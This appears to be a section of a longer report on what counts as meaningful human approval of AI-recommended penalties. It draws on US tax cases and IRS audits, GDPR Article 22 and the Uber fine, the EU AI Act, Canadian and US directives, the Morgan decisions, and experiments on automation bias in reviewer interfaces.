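In *Computer Sciences Corporation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), Judge Lauber of the U.S. Tax Court addressed how carefully a supervisor must review a penalty when approval is required. The case did not involve AI, but its record shows in unusual detail how a supervisor approved a very large penalty.

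Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), an information technology company, made a large gain in its 2013 tax year by selling a business. To offset the gain, it exchanged shares that had lost value for securities from one of its subsidiaries, sold some of those securities to a bank, and claimed a capital loss of $651.2 million. The IRS rejected the loss and proposed a 20% penalty. At the 35% corporate tax rate of the time, the loss would have saved CSC $227.9 million in tax, so the proposed penalty came to $45.6 million.

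CSC's defence was harder to assess. A company can avoid this penalty if it disclosed the relevant facts with its return and had a reasonable basis for its position. CSC said it had disclosed them on Form 8886, but under Treasury regulations only Form 8275 or Form 8275-R counts.

Steven Herrera, the IRS agent who examined the return, recommended the penalty. His supervisor, Richard Guastello, approved it four times in 2017.

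| Date | What Guastello signed or initialled | CSC's arguments to the IRS by then |
|---|---|---|
| March 22 | the draft notice proposing the penalty, on the day he received it | no meeting yet about the penalty |
| April 1 | a penalty worksheet | one meeting, on March 23 |
| April 21 | a penalty summary sheet | a second meeting and a written submission |
| May 15 | the letter formally notifying CSC | the same |

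Herrera had filled in the worksheet. Step 6 asked whether CSC had attached Form 8275 or 8275-R to its return. He correctly answered no, and the instructions sent him to step 8, skipping the question of whether CSC had a reasonable basis. Step 8 asked about a separate defence, reasonable cause. CSC had obtained a legal opinion on the transaction but refused to disclose it, so Herrera answered no again, which under the worksheet meant that the penalty applied.

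CSC accepted that Guastello had signed in time, but argued that "bare signatures" were not enough and that approval required a reasoned decision about the particular taxpayer, explained in writing. It said Guastello had not meaningfully reviewed the penalty because he had not considered the reasonable-basis defence.

The U.S. Tax Court disagreed. Congress had required written approval, and Guastello had given it. The court followed *Belair Woods* and other decisions in which it had refused to examine how thoroughly a supervisor reviewed a penalty. According to the opinion, no court has held that section 6751(b) requires "any particular level of substantive review". Courts do check when the supervisor gave approval, because approval is meaningless once the supervisor can no longer refuse.

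CSC also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. The Tax Court gave three reasons why the Act did not apply. First, the court was already deciding for itself whether CSC owed the penalty, under separate procedures older than the Act. Second, a supervisor's approval was only one step towards a final decision, since the IRS could still drop the penalty. Third, CSC could challenge a missing approval in the same case.

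A supervisor's refusal is not final either. If Guastello had refused, IRS lawyers could still have sought the same penalty in court with approval from their own supervisor. This can be useful if new evidence appears, but it limits the first supervisor's authority. An agency that adopted the rule under study would need to decide whether someone else could revive a penalty the reviewer had rejected.

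The court then held that even if the Act applied, the file showed reasoned decision-making. Guastello's handwritten notes recorded CSC's argument that it had "flagged" the issue on its return. He had attended the April meeting and approved the penalty again after CSC's written submission. He was also entitled to rely on the regulation about forms without deciding whether it was valid.

The notes and meetings are much better evidence of review than the signatures. The first signature satisfied the law by itself, although Guastello signed on the day the draft arrived, before CSC had met the examiners. The rest of the file suggests that he listened to CSC's argument about disclosure. It doesn't establish that he considered whether CSC had a reasonable basis for claiming the loss, because under the regulation he never had to decide that.

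The four signatures also give less protection than four independent reviews would. If the regulation about forms is invalid, as CSC claims, each approval has the same flaw. An AI system that followed the worksheet would repeat the mistake for every company that used a different form. A supervisor who checked whether the system followed the worksheet would find nothing wrong.

The ruling decided only whether the IRS had obtained valid approval. CSC can still argue at trial that the regulation is invalid and that it had a reasonable basis, so it may avoid the penalty. No appeal or final decision seems to have followed yet. Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Tax Court Memorandum Decision Upholds IRS Penalties on Conservation Easement Deduction* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Tax Court again accepted a supervisor's signature as sufficient, in a case about a charitable deduction.

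By this standard, both hypothetical reviewers in the factory's case gave valid approval, even the one who checked only the multiplication. Some laws outside US tax require more than a signature, but a legislature that copied section 6751(b) would require only nominal approval, even if it hoped for substantive review.

### Missing and backdated approvals

Even a rule that requires only a signature can be hard to enforce. In *LakePoint* (2023), the Tax Court found that an IRS supervisor had backdated the approval of some penalties. IRS lawyers knew or should have known that their account of the date was wrong, but did not tell the court promptly. The court held that the IRS should pay monetary sanctions.

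The IRS then reviewed 1,268 cases involving the same kind of transaction, in which investors jointly acquire land, give up rights to develop it and claim charitable deductions that the IRS considers excessive. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, checked the results in *Procedures Are Needed to Prevent Backdating Penalty Approvals* (2026). Thirteen cases, all already in Tax Court, lacked valid approval. In seven of them, supervisors had backdated their approvals, and the IRS gave up more than $68 million in penalties, an average of nearly $10 million per case. In the other six, someone had added an alternative penalty after the supervisor approved the main one, and the IRS gave up only the added penalty.

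The IRS found 13 of 1,268 approvals invalid, or about 1%. That figure leaves out any approvals that were valid but careless, and it may not include every invalid one. In six more cases, TIGTA could not confirm that the supervisor had approved in time because documents were missing, although the IRS maintained that other records were sufficient.

An earlier audit, TIGTA's *Few Accuracy-Related Penalties Are Proposed in Large Business Examinations* (2019), found a higher rate. Auditors sampled 50 penalised returns from large businesses. In four (8%), they found no sign of supervisor approval, or the approval was late. In another three, they found no sign that the supervisor had been actively involved in developing the penalty. TIGTA estimated that 26 of the 280 returns it had sampled from had one of these problems, but because the sample was small, the true number could have been anywhere from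 two to 50.

The IRS's own quality reviewers had reported lower rates of missing approval, averaging 1.3% in 2016 and 4% in 2017. An agency that relies on its own checks may therefore underestimate the problem. The IRS manual told managers to give each penalty a "meaningful review", and CSC later asked the Tax Court to enforce that instruction.

According to the 2026 audit, IRS lawyers detected some of the invalid approvals by examining the electronic properties of penalty forms. Someone had edited the forms after the supervisor signed, without getting a new signature. Partly because of this, the IRS gave up penalties in six of the 13 cases. TIGTA recommended that the IRS promote digital approvals, because a secure digital signature makes backdating harder and later changes easier to detect. The IRS agreed but did not make digital approvals compulsory.

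The IRS also had no policy against backdating, which limited its ability to discipline the people involved. They received punishments ranging from counselling letters to written reprimands. The IRS has now agreed to tell its staff that backdating is not appropriate.

A secure digital signature can establish who approved a penalty, when they approved it, and whether the document has changed since. Detecting changes would be especially useful with AI, because a system may produce a new recommendation whenever its data change. If an official approved a $110,000 penalty and the system later raised it to $140,000, the old signature should no longer be valid. But even a secure signature can't establish that the official searched for the factory's missing reports.

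### What happened to penalties on appeal

Neither audit measured how many wrong penalties supervisors caught, but the 2019 audit reports what happened to penalties after examiners proposed them. From 2015 to 2017, IRS examiners proposed accuracy-related penalties on 519 large-business returns, averaging about $3.5 million each. Companies took 308 of these to the IRS's independent appeals office, which had finished with 195 by December 2018. It left 12 unchanged, reduced 30 and eliminated 153, removing $764.6 million of the $772.9 million at stake, or 98.9%.

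Companies presumably appealed the penalties they thought weakest, so these cases are not typical. But even if every penalty they did not appeal was sound, the appeals office reduced or eliminated 45% of the 406 penalties whose outcome was known.

The appeals office can give up a penalty because the IRS might lose in court, which examiners are not allowed to do, and it can consider new information, so the figure does not mean that 45% were wrong. But supervisors had presumably approved most of these penalties, and the figures make it seem unlikely that approval removed most of the doubtful ones.

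In 92 of the 153 cases where the penalty disappeared entirely, no additional tax was left to penalise. A supervisor who checked only whether the penalty followed from the examiner's findings would have missed the problem, because it was in the findings.

IRS procedures also required a supervisor to approve some decisions not to penalize companies that had substantially understated their tax. The rule under study has no such safeguard. The IRS did not always follow its own requirement. In a second sample of 50 returns with more tax to pay but no penalty, TIGTA found no sign of the supervisor's approval in 13. The IRS agreed in four cases and disputed the other nine because the paper files were missing or incomplete.

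### The dispute over stricter requirements

People who commented on the 2024 regulations asked for signatures with automatic timestamps, a narrower definition of a supervisor, and rules on who could approve penalties above a certain dollar amount. The Treasury rejected all of these. The final regulations don't require a signature. Any writing is enough if the circumstances make clear that the supervisor meant it as approval.

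The Treasury argued that more formalities would let taxpayers escape deserved penalties whenever an IRS employee missed a step. The backdating cases support this argument, because the IRS gave up $68 million over faulty approvals and nobody had to show that the penalties themselves were wrong. If the penalties were deserved, the effect was the same as that of a false override. Townsend has little sympathy for taxpayers who challenge penalties on these grounds, and describes CSC as trying to avoid a penalty because of a "supposed IRS footfault".

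The argument is less convincing against a dollar threshold. The Treasury said that the proposal was outside the scope of the regulations and, together with other suggestions, would create "laborious formalities". It did not claim that a $5 million penalty needs no more care than a $500 one, or estimate how many valid penalties the IRS would lose. An agency could lose fewer valid penalties by holding a penalty that lacked approval until an official had properly reviewed it, instead of cancelling it. Officials would then have less reason to backdate their approvals.

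Critics of the regulations also want earlier approval. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers' interests within the IRS, argues that the earlier a supervisor approves a penalty, the harder it is for an examiner to use it as a bargaining chip. The Treasury replied that no commenter had identified a real example of such bargaining and that no court had found one. But this is weak evidence that such bargaining doesn't happen, because a taxpayer who gives in to a threat usually settles, so the threat never comes before a judge.

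A bill in Congress, the Fair and Accountable IRS Reviews Act, would adopt the Advocate's approach by requiring the supervisor to approve a penalty before the IRS sends the taxpayer anything in writing about it. The bill was still a proposal when TIGTA described it in May 2026.

Earlier approval might prevent threats, but it can make errors harder to catch. Guastello's signature on March 22 would probably have met the bill's deadline, although it was the least informed of the four. By April 21 he had heard CSC's arguments and could have refused because of them. The rule under study is mainly a safeguard against mistakes, so the official should wait for the company's reply before deciding whether to approve the penalty. The factory's manager may be the only person who knows that three of the reports went in under an old number.

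## What other laws count as a human decision

US tax law accepts a supervisor's signature regardless of how carefully the supervisor examined the penalty. European privacy law does test how carefully a person examined a decision, and rules in Britain, Canada and the United States apply weaker tests. But the strictest tests protect individuals, and penalties above $100,000 probably fall mostly on companies.

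### When a human approval is too thin to count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A fine has legal effects, whatever its size. The law makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that another law authorises with suitable protections. A regulator can normally use only the last exception, because fines don't usually depend on a contract or the person's agreement.

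Under EU guidelines, an agency cannot get around the word "solely" by having an official click "approve" on every case. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, ministers quoted the guidelines' requirement that human oversight be meaningful and more than a symbolic act.

The EU's highest court went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after getting her credit score from SCHUFA, a German company that rates how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This applies even when a human makes the final decision, according to a paper published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025).

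By the same reasoning, an AI system's recommendation could be the real decision if officials nearly always adopt it. But SCHUFA and the lender were separate businesses, and the court worried that neither would give the woman an explanation. A regulator that runs its own system can be made to explain the whole process, so a court might treat its penalties less strictly.

It is also unclear what counts as "strongly". As with the Polish job counsellors, the rate of agreement can't settle this, because even a perfect reviewer would accept 95% of the illustrative agency's recommendations. Settling it requires examining how officials review the recommendations.

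### The Dutch authority's three conditions

The Dutch data protection authority has done more than most to work out what such an examination should look for. In July 2025 it issued guidance, announced in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), on how organisations can make human intervention meaningful. Two weeks later it applied the same ideas to the Dutch tax authority, which can fine people.

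According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an explanation attached to its letter, human intervention is meaningful if a person's assessment determines the consequences instead of the computer's. The authority set three conditions:

- The official has all the relevant data, including anything the affected person can add, and can take individual circumstances into account.
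- The official is competent to decide, has had training, and understands in broad terms how the tool reaches its result.
- The official can go against the algorithm, does so when necessary, and doesn't accept its output too quickly.

Time pressure or a confusing system can undermine the last condition. The authority warned that a decision might then count as "solely automated" even though an official took part in it.

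If the factory belonged to a sole trader, Article 22 would apply. The reviewer who checked only the multiplication would probably fail this test and the one who searched the filings by company name would probably pass, so the test is close to the distinction between nominal and substantive approval.

The tax authority could not show that its reviews met this standard. It was using more than 100 tools to select tax returns and other cases for attention, the oldest dating from the mid-1990s. It reported human intervention for over three-quarters of the tools and none for nearly 15%, and did not know about the rest. The data protection authority did not accept the first figure as proof that the intervention was meaningful, and told the tax authority to investigate. Michigan's category of "some human participation" also did not show whether the participation was meaningful.

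The authority also insisted that human review come before an agency lets a tool's output take effect. A law that permits automated decisions may include a right of appeal as a protection, but that right doesn't turn an automated decision into a human one.

These conditions are one regulator's reading of Article 22, and courts may read it differently. An earlier draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on EU guidelines, academic work, some court decisions and the experience of the authority's staff. It also quoted a complaint that court precedents are scarce.

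### A threshold leaves automated decisions below it

Article 22 of the GDPR creates a problem for the $100,000 rule, however well officials review the larger penalties. If smaller penalties take effect without an official's involvement, each one imposed on an individual is a solely automated decision with legal effects. In the EU, that is unlawful unless a statute authorises it and protects the people fined. A legislature in the EU that copied the rule would need to pass such a statute for the smaller fines or require some human decision on them too.

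Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised, however, that public bodies do not need special legislation to use automated tools to choose whom to check, provided they have dealt with the risk of discrimination and an official meaningfully reviews the case before it has significant consequences. Most targeting tools that regulators use today could meet these conditions.

The tax authority's specialists suggested that selecting cases above a fixed amount was easy to justify because more money is at risk. The data protection authority replied that this can be justified if statistical analysis supports it. It had also advised that selecting people by amount counts as profiling when the agency assumes that certain risks usually arise above that amount. A regulator that used a $100,000 threshold to decide whom to investigate would therefore need data to justify it. Using the threshold to give people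 an extra review is less objectionable, although people just below it might ask for the same data.

### The €825 million fine on Uber

Uber received the largest penalty so far under Article 22 for letting software act alone. Between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber automatically deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers rated a driver too low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, which the Dutch authority handled because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

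In a decision dated 17 August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being" (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*).

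The case doesn't settle how carefully a human reviewer must look. CNIL, the French regulator, worked on it with its Dutch counterpart. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the finding rested on a "complete absence of human intervention", so nobody had to decide whether a hurried review would have been enough.

Uber disputes part of the finding and told Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that its policies include human reviews. According to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026), a compliance firm's blog post, Uber says that a person reviewed every permanent deactivation and that suspensions for suspected fraud were generally short. Uber has appealed. If a court accepts that people reviewed the permanent deactivations, it may have to examine what those reviews involved.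 A ruling on that would be much more useful for penalty approval than the original decision.

EU law is already stricter for platform work. Kaamel notes that the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account. The people who oversee the automated systems must have the competence and authority to override them. A worker who asks for a review should normally get a reasoned written reply within two weeks. The directive is closer to the rule under study than Article 22 is, because it states who must decide and avoids argument over the word "solely".

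Article 22 may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the individual right with a list of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) described the law as still changing in August 2026, and argued that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have differed under the proposed text.

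### What protects a company

Article 22 does not cover companies, because the GDPR protects only people. It would not have helped Uber if the Dutch authority had let software decide that the company owed €825 million. It does cover a driver who loses a week's income because of an automated decision.

Sole traders keep their rights under Article 22 when a regulator fines them over their business, because they are people. So do directors who are fined personally. Article 22 can therefore cover a $6,000 penalty on a self-employed plumber but not a $6 million penalty on a chemical company. A $100,000 threshold does nearly the reverse, since it covers the company's penalty and leaves out the plumber's.

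Companies have to rely on ordinary administrative law. The Dutch General Administrative Law Act has a rule very similar to the one under study, though it predates modern AI. If the fine for a violation can exceed €340, the person who wrote the report on the violation normally can't be authorised to impose the fine, and the offender must have a chance to respond first. The rule protects companies as well as individuals. It depends on the maximum fine the law allows, so an inspector can't avoid it by proposing a smaller one. But it assumes that a human wrote the report. If software writes it, separating the two roles doesn't guarantee that the official who imposes the fine will look beyond what the software found.

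Germany bases its limit on automated decisions on discretion instead of money. Its law on administrative procedure allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves no discretion or evaluative judgement. German regulatory fines follow a separate statute, so the rule doesn't directly cover most penalties, but it would still be a sensible model. Under such a rule, software could charge a fixed sum for a late form, but an official would have to decide how much credit to give a company for cooperating.

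### Britain now allows most automated decisions

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

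The definition is similar to the European one, but the consequences of not meeting it are much smaller. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform the person affected, let that person make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. Under data protection law, a regulator could therefore fine a sole trader without a human reviewer, but it would still need a legal power to automate the decision.

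In guidance on AI written before the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, said reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should weigh it up, consider all the input data and take other factors into account. Routinely applying the recommendation would not be enough. A regulator designing an approval rule could adopt that standard almost word for word, but in Britain, too, data protection law would not give a fined company the right to enforce it.

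### The EU's AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires providers (the businesses or agencies that develop a system) to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

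Article 14 covers much of what a penalty reviewer needs, but it does not generally require anyone to examine each case before a decision takes effect. Only certain biometric identifications need separate confirmation by two people, and even there the Act allows exceptions. The results of the flight experiment also suggest that being aware of automation bias is a weak protection. Laux and Ruschemeier make the related criticism that the Act puts the duty on providers, although automation bias also depends on the workplace where officials use the system.

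None of this applies yet. A 2026 amendment delayed the duties for the main list of high-risk uses, Annex III, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). Duties for AI in regulated products follow in August 2028. The Act should take full effect that year, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

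### Would a penalty tool be high-risk?

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. For most civil penalties on companies, a tool that recommends the penalty is probably not high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat Annex III as an exhaustive list. A system is high-risk under the annex only if its intended purpose matches one of the listed uses, however much it affects someone. These uses fall into eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice.

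The Act's high-risk law enforcement category mostly covers uses that concern criminal offences, such as assessing the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation or profiling people to detect crimes. A civil penalty for missing emissions reports involves no criminal offence. According to the Act's introductory recitals, systems meant specifically for the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. An AI tool that calculates tax penalties could therefore fall outside this category even if the penalties are very large. If the same authority used the tool to build criminal cases, that use would need a separate assessment.

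The next candidate is the administration of justice, which includes systems that help judicial authorities research the facts and apply the law to them. Recommending a penalty is that kind of work, but a regulator is not normally a judicial authority. The same software could therefore be high-risk and subject to Article 14 when a judge uses it, but not when an inspector does.

Public benefits are a clearer case. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, and to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A European version of Robodebt, or of the part of Michigan's system that demanded benefits back, would probably be high-risk.

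Several uses in Annex III also cover only the assessment of natural persons. Under the draft guidelines, a tool intended only to assess companies falls outside those uses. The Commission gives the example of a credit-scoring system that looks only at a company's data and balance sheet, which is not high-risk. A tool intended to assess both people and companies is covered, even if it mostly assesses companies. A regulator that deals only with companies may therefore fall outside a listed use, even if that use resembles penalty work.

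The European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change what a system is for, so a provider can't make a high-risk tool low-risk by requiring an official to approve its output. The provider can claim an exemption if the tool does only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people. Splitting the work between modules doesn't make the tool low-risk either, because the Commission's guidelines treat modules that jointly influence a decision as a single system.

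Under Article 22, a decision falls outside the ban if it involves meaningful human intervention, which gives an agency a reason to provide that intervention and perhaps to exaggerate it. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the duty of human oversight comes after classification, so nobody gains an exemption by pretending to have it.

The European Commission published the guidelines in May 2026 as a draft for comment, so they could still change. But a final version could hardly add ordinary corporate penalties to Annex III, which doesn't list them. Adding them would require amending the annex itself, which the Act allows the Commission to do if a new use falls within the eight existing areas and poses comparable risks.

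### Instructions to government departments in Canada and the US

Canada's federal Treasury Board issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 and amended it in 2025. The directive's scope depends on the decision being made, not on whether the person affected is an individual. It covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. Departments answer a questionnaire about each system, including its effects on the economic interests of businesses, and the score places the system in one of four impact levels.

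A human must make the final decision at the top two levels, while the system may decide alone at the lower two. The level depends partly on how reversible the harm is. A government can refund a fine, so a department might classify a penalty tool at level two, where the directive describes effects as moderate and likely to be reversible. The factory would then have no right to a human decision on its $140,000 penalty. But the harm would be much harder to reverse if a fine bankrupted a small company before it won its appeal.

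The directive's requirements become more detailed as the level rises. At level two, staff need documentation on how the system works, and at level three they have to complete training. Departments must also explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge the result. But where a human has to decide, the directive doesn't set out what that person must read or how to tell whether they considered it.

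The equivalent American instruction is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's budget office issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for federal agencies using "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or certain other interests. An agency can't avoid the label by having a human oversee the decision, and the AI Act is similar in this respect.

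Agencies have to test high-impact AI systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected should have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices. Their chief AI officers can waive some of them with a written justification.

It is less clear whether a penalty on a company counts. The memorandum's definition covers effects on "entities" as well as individuals, and mentions civil rights, privacy, access to government services, health and safety. A fine for missing reports is a binding legal burden, but it isn't an obvious example of any of these, so an agency could argue that its penalty tool is ordinary software. Like the ACUS recommendation, the memorandum is addressed to agencies, so a company probably couldn't use a breach of it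 to get a penalty cancelled. The memorandum doesn't apply to state regulators, such as Michigan's.

### "The one who decides must hear"

Long before AI, American courts dealt with officials who signed other people's work. In the best-known dispute, the Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum prices that livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. The law required a full hearing, but the agents alleged that the Secretary had set the prices without hearing or reading the evidence or their arguments, and had relied on what his staff told him.

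In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that an order would be invalid if the official who made the decision had not considered the evidence for it. "The one who decides must hear," Chief Justice Hughes wrote. The Secretary of Agriculture didn't have to sit through the testimony. An examiner could take the evidence, and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it.

This is the American doctrine closest to substantive approval, and it protects businesses, since commercial agents brought the case. It would seem to allow an AI system to sort and summarise a file. It probably would not allow an official to sign whatever penalty the system recommends, at least where a statute requires a hearing. Many penalties fall under laws that require less, and for those a court would more likely ask what process is due under *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

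The case then went back to a lower court, where the Secretary testified. The record ran to more than 10,000 pages, and he said he had "dipped into it from time to time to get its drift". He had also read the agents' brief and talked to his staff. In 1938 the Supreme Court declined to rule on whether he had read enough. It instead struck down the order because the officials who had argued the government's side had also drafted the findings, and the agents had never had a fair chance to know and answer the government's claims.

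That second ruling may be more useful against AI recommendations than the first. A system that calculates a penalty and drafts the finding of violation has much the same role as the Secretary's staff. If the factory never sees the system's list before an official adopts it, the factory can't point out any mistakes in it.

The 1936 rule lost most of its force in 1941. The dispute had reached the Supreme Court again after a lower court let lawyers question the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. In *United States v. Morgan*, Justice Frankfurter wrote that the questioning should never have happened, because courts don't cross-examine judges about how they reached a verdict, and they owe officials the same respect.

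Together, the decisions require an official to consider the evidence but usually prevent the company from finding out whether the official did. But in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed questioning of officials when there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, or when an agency has made no formal findings and a court has no other way to review the decision. A company that suspects only carelessness will rarely have enough evidence to be allowed to question the official.

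Electronic records could change this a little. If an agency's log showed that an official had a 900-page file open for 40 seconds before approving a penalty, nobody would need to ask what the official was thinking. A court could still refuse to look at the log, because courts normally review only the record on which the agency based its decision. Legislators could prevent that by making the log part of the record.

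The Dutch authority avoids this difficulty because it is a regulator, not a court. It can ask a tax office what information its staff see, how much time they have and how often they disagree with a tool. It can also examine the review process in general without accusing any official of bad faith. This seems a much better way to catch nominal approval than waiting for a company to sue.

### Whether an official may impose the penalty at all

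For some federal penalties, an agency official can't make the final decision, however careful the official is. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had imposed a $300,000 penalty on George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and his firm for securities fraud, after one of the agency's judges heard the case. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the Seventh Amendment entitled Jarkesy and his firm to a jury trial in federal court, because the claim resembled a traditional fraud lawsuit and the penalty was meant to punish.

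*Jarkesy* doesn't require a jury for every penalty. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court allowed OSHA to impose workplace-safety penalties without a jury because Congress had created duties unknown to older law. The *Jarkesy* majority distinguished that case and did not overrule it. A duty to file emissions reports looks more like a safety rule than like fraud, so the factory's penalty might not require a jury, but lower courts have had to work out where the boundary lies. The Seventh Amendment's jury right also doesn't bind the states.

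The next dispute concerned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million in 2024 over their handling of customers' location data. The FCC can order a fine itself, but if a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue, and the company can then get a jury trial. One appeals court held in 2025 that the jury trial came too late and cancelled AT&T's fine. Another court upheld Verizon's fine, reasoning that Verizon could have had a jury trial if it had refused to pay. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear both cases.

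An official's approval has a different legal effect under each of the two views. If an agency's order binds the company, approval completes the penalty, and the constitutional question is whether the agency may impose it without a jury. If the order is only a demand for payment, and the government must later prove its case in court, approval starts a process in which a judge or jury may make the decision. An approval rule modelled on the FCC's procedure would need to specify which of these counts as a penalty "taking effect".

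The reviewer is still necessary when companies have a right to a jury, because most companies settle or pay. In those cases no judge or jury sees the evidence, and the official who approved the demand may be the only person outside the company who checked it. *Jarkesy* may even increase the pressure to settle quickly, since a trial is slow and expensive for the agency too.

### The tests compared

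In the table, the British test includes the British guidance, and Article 22 includes the Dutch authority's conditions. The last column is about civil penalties that a regulator imposes on a company.

| Test | Evidence | Competence | Authority to refuse | Recorded reasons | Remedy | Does it protect a fined company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | all relevant data, including what the person can add | training and a broad understanding of the tool | must be able and willing to go against it | not required by Article 22 itself | complaint to the privacy regulator, or court | no, only individuals |
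| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | enough to interpret the output | training and awareness of automation bias | must be able to override or reverse the output | system logs, and an explanation in some cases | complaint to the supervising authority | rarely, as few penalty tools are high-risk |
| UK Act of 2025 | all input data and other relevant factors | enough to challenge the recommendation | must be able to go against it | information about the decision | human intervention and a right to contest | no, only individuals |
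| Canada's directive | no set standard | training that increases with the impact level | a human decides at levels three and four | explanation to those affected | existing appeals and court review | yes, but perhaps without a human decision |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | no set standard | training for operators | "suitable" oversight | impact assessment of the system, not each case | human review or appeal where appropriate | uncertain |
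| *Morgan* decisions | the evidence, which staff may summarise | no set standard | the official must make the decision | findings, but no account of the official's thinking | a court can cancel the order | yes, where the law requires a hearing |

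## What the reviewer sees, and in what order

An official can have all the evidence that the Dutch conditions require and still read the AI's figure first, and then open the records only to confirm it. An agency can try to prevent this by redesigning the reviewer's screen. Researchers have tested many designs, and most of those that help people reject wrong advice also make them less likely to accept correct advice.

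### Judging before seeing the advice

In one design, the reviewer records a finding and a penalty amount before seeing the AI's. This limits anchoring because the reviewer has to work out the amount from the evidence instead of adjusting the AI's figure. It also makes disagreement hard to overlook, since a reviewer who has already written "11 reports" will notice if the AI counted 14.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) reports a test in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 animal X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's flags together with the image, and eight had to make a provisional diagnosis first. Those who saw the flags immediately agreed with 71% of them, compared with 65% for those who made a diagnosis first. Most of the difference came from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. On critical findings the gap was only two percentage points, so the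 radiologists may have been more careful when a mistake mattered more. Officials might take the same care with large penalties.

Judging first took no extra time: both groups spent about three minutes per image. On findings that radiologists rarely dispute, it lowered accuracy from 96% to 94% when the AI was right and raised it from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong. With 19 people, differences this small could easily be chance. The AI alone was right on 94% of all findings, and neither group did better than 91%.

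When the AI is the better judge, the danger is that people stick to their first answer. The eight radiologists who judged first revised only about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, after allowing for who was right. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave advice too little weight compared with their own first opinion.

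People seem more willing to move towards the AI's answer when it is a quantity. The medical experts who estimated percentages of tumour cells had also made their own estimates without AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* calculates that they then moved about halfway towards the AI's figure, and further under time pressure. A reviewer who moved halfway from $110,000 to $140,000 would settle on $125,000, which can't be right because the penalty is $10,000 per missing report. The screen should therefore ask for the number of missing reports separately from the amount.

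Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer also gives people a chance to admit that they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying participants for correct answers raised the rate with advice only to 7%. An official who can't tell whether a report arrived should ask the company, and is more likely to notice being unsure before seeing the system's answer.

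### Steps that make people think before accepting

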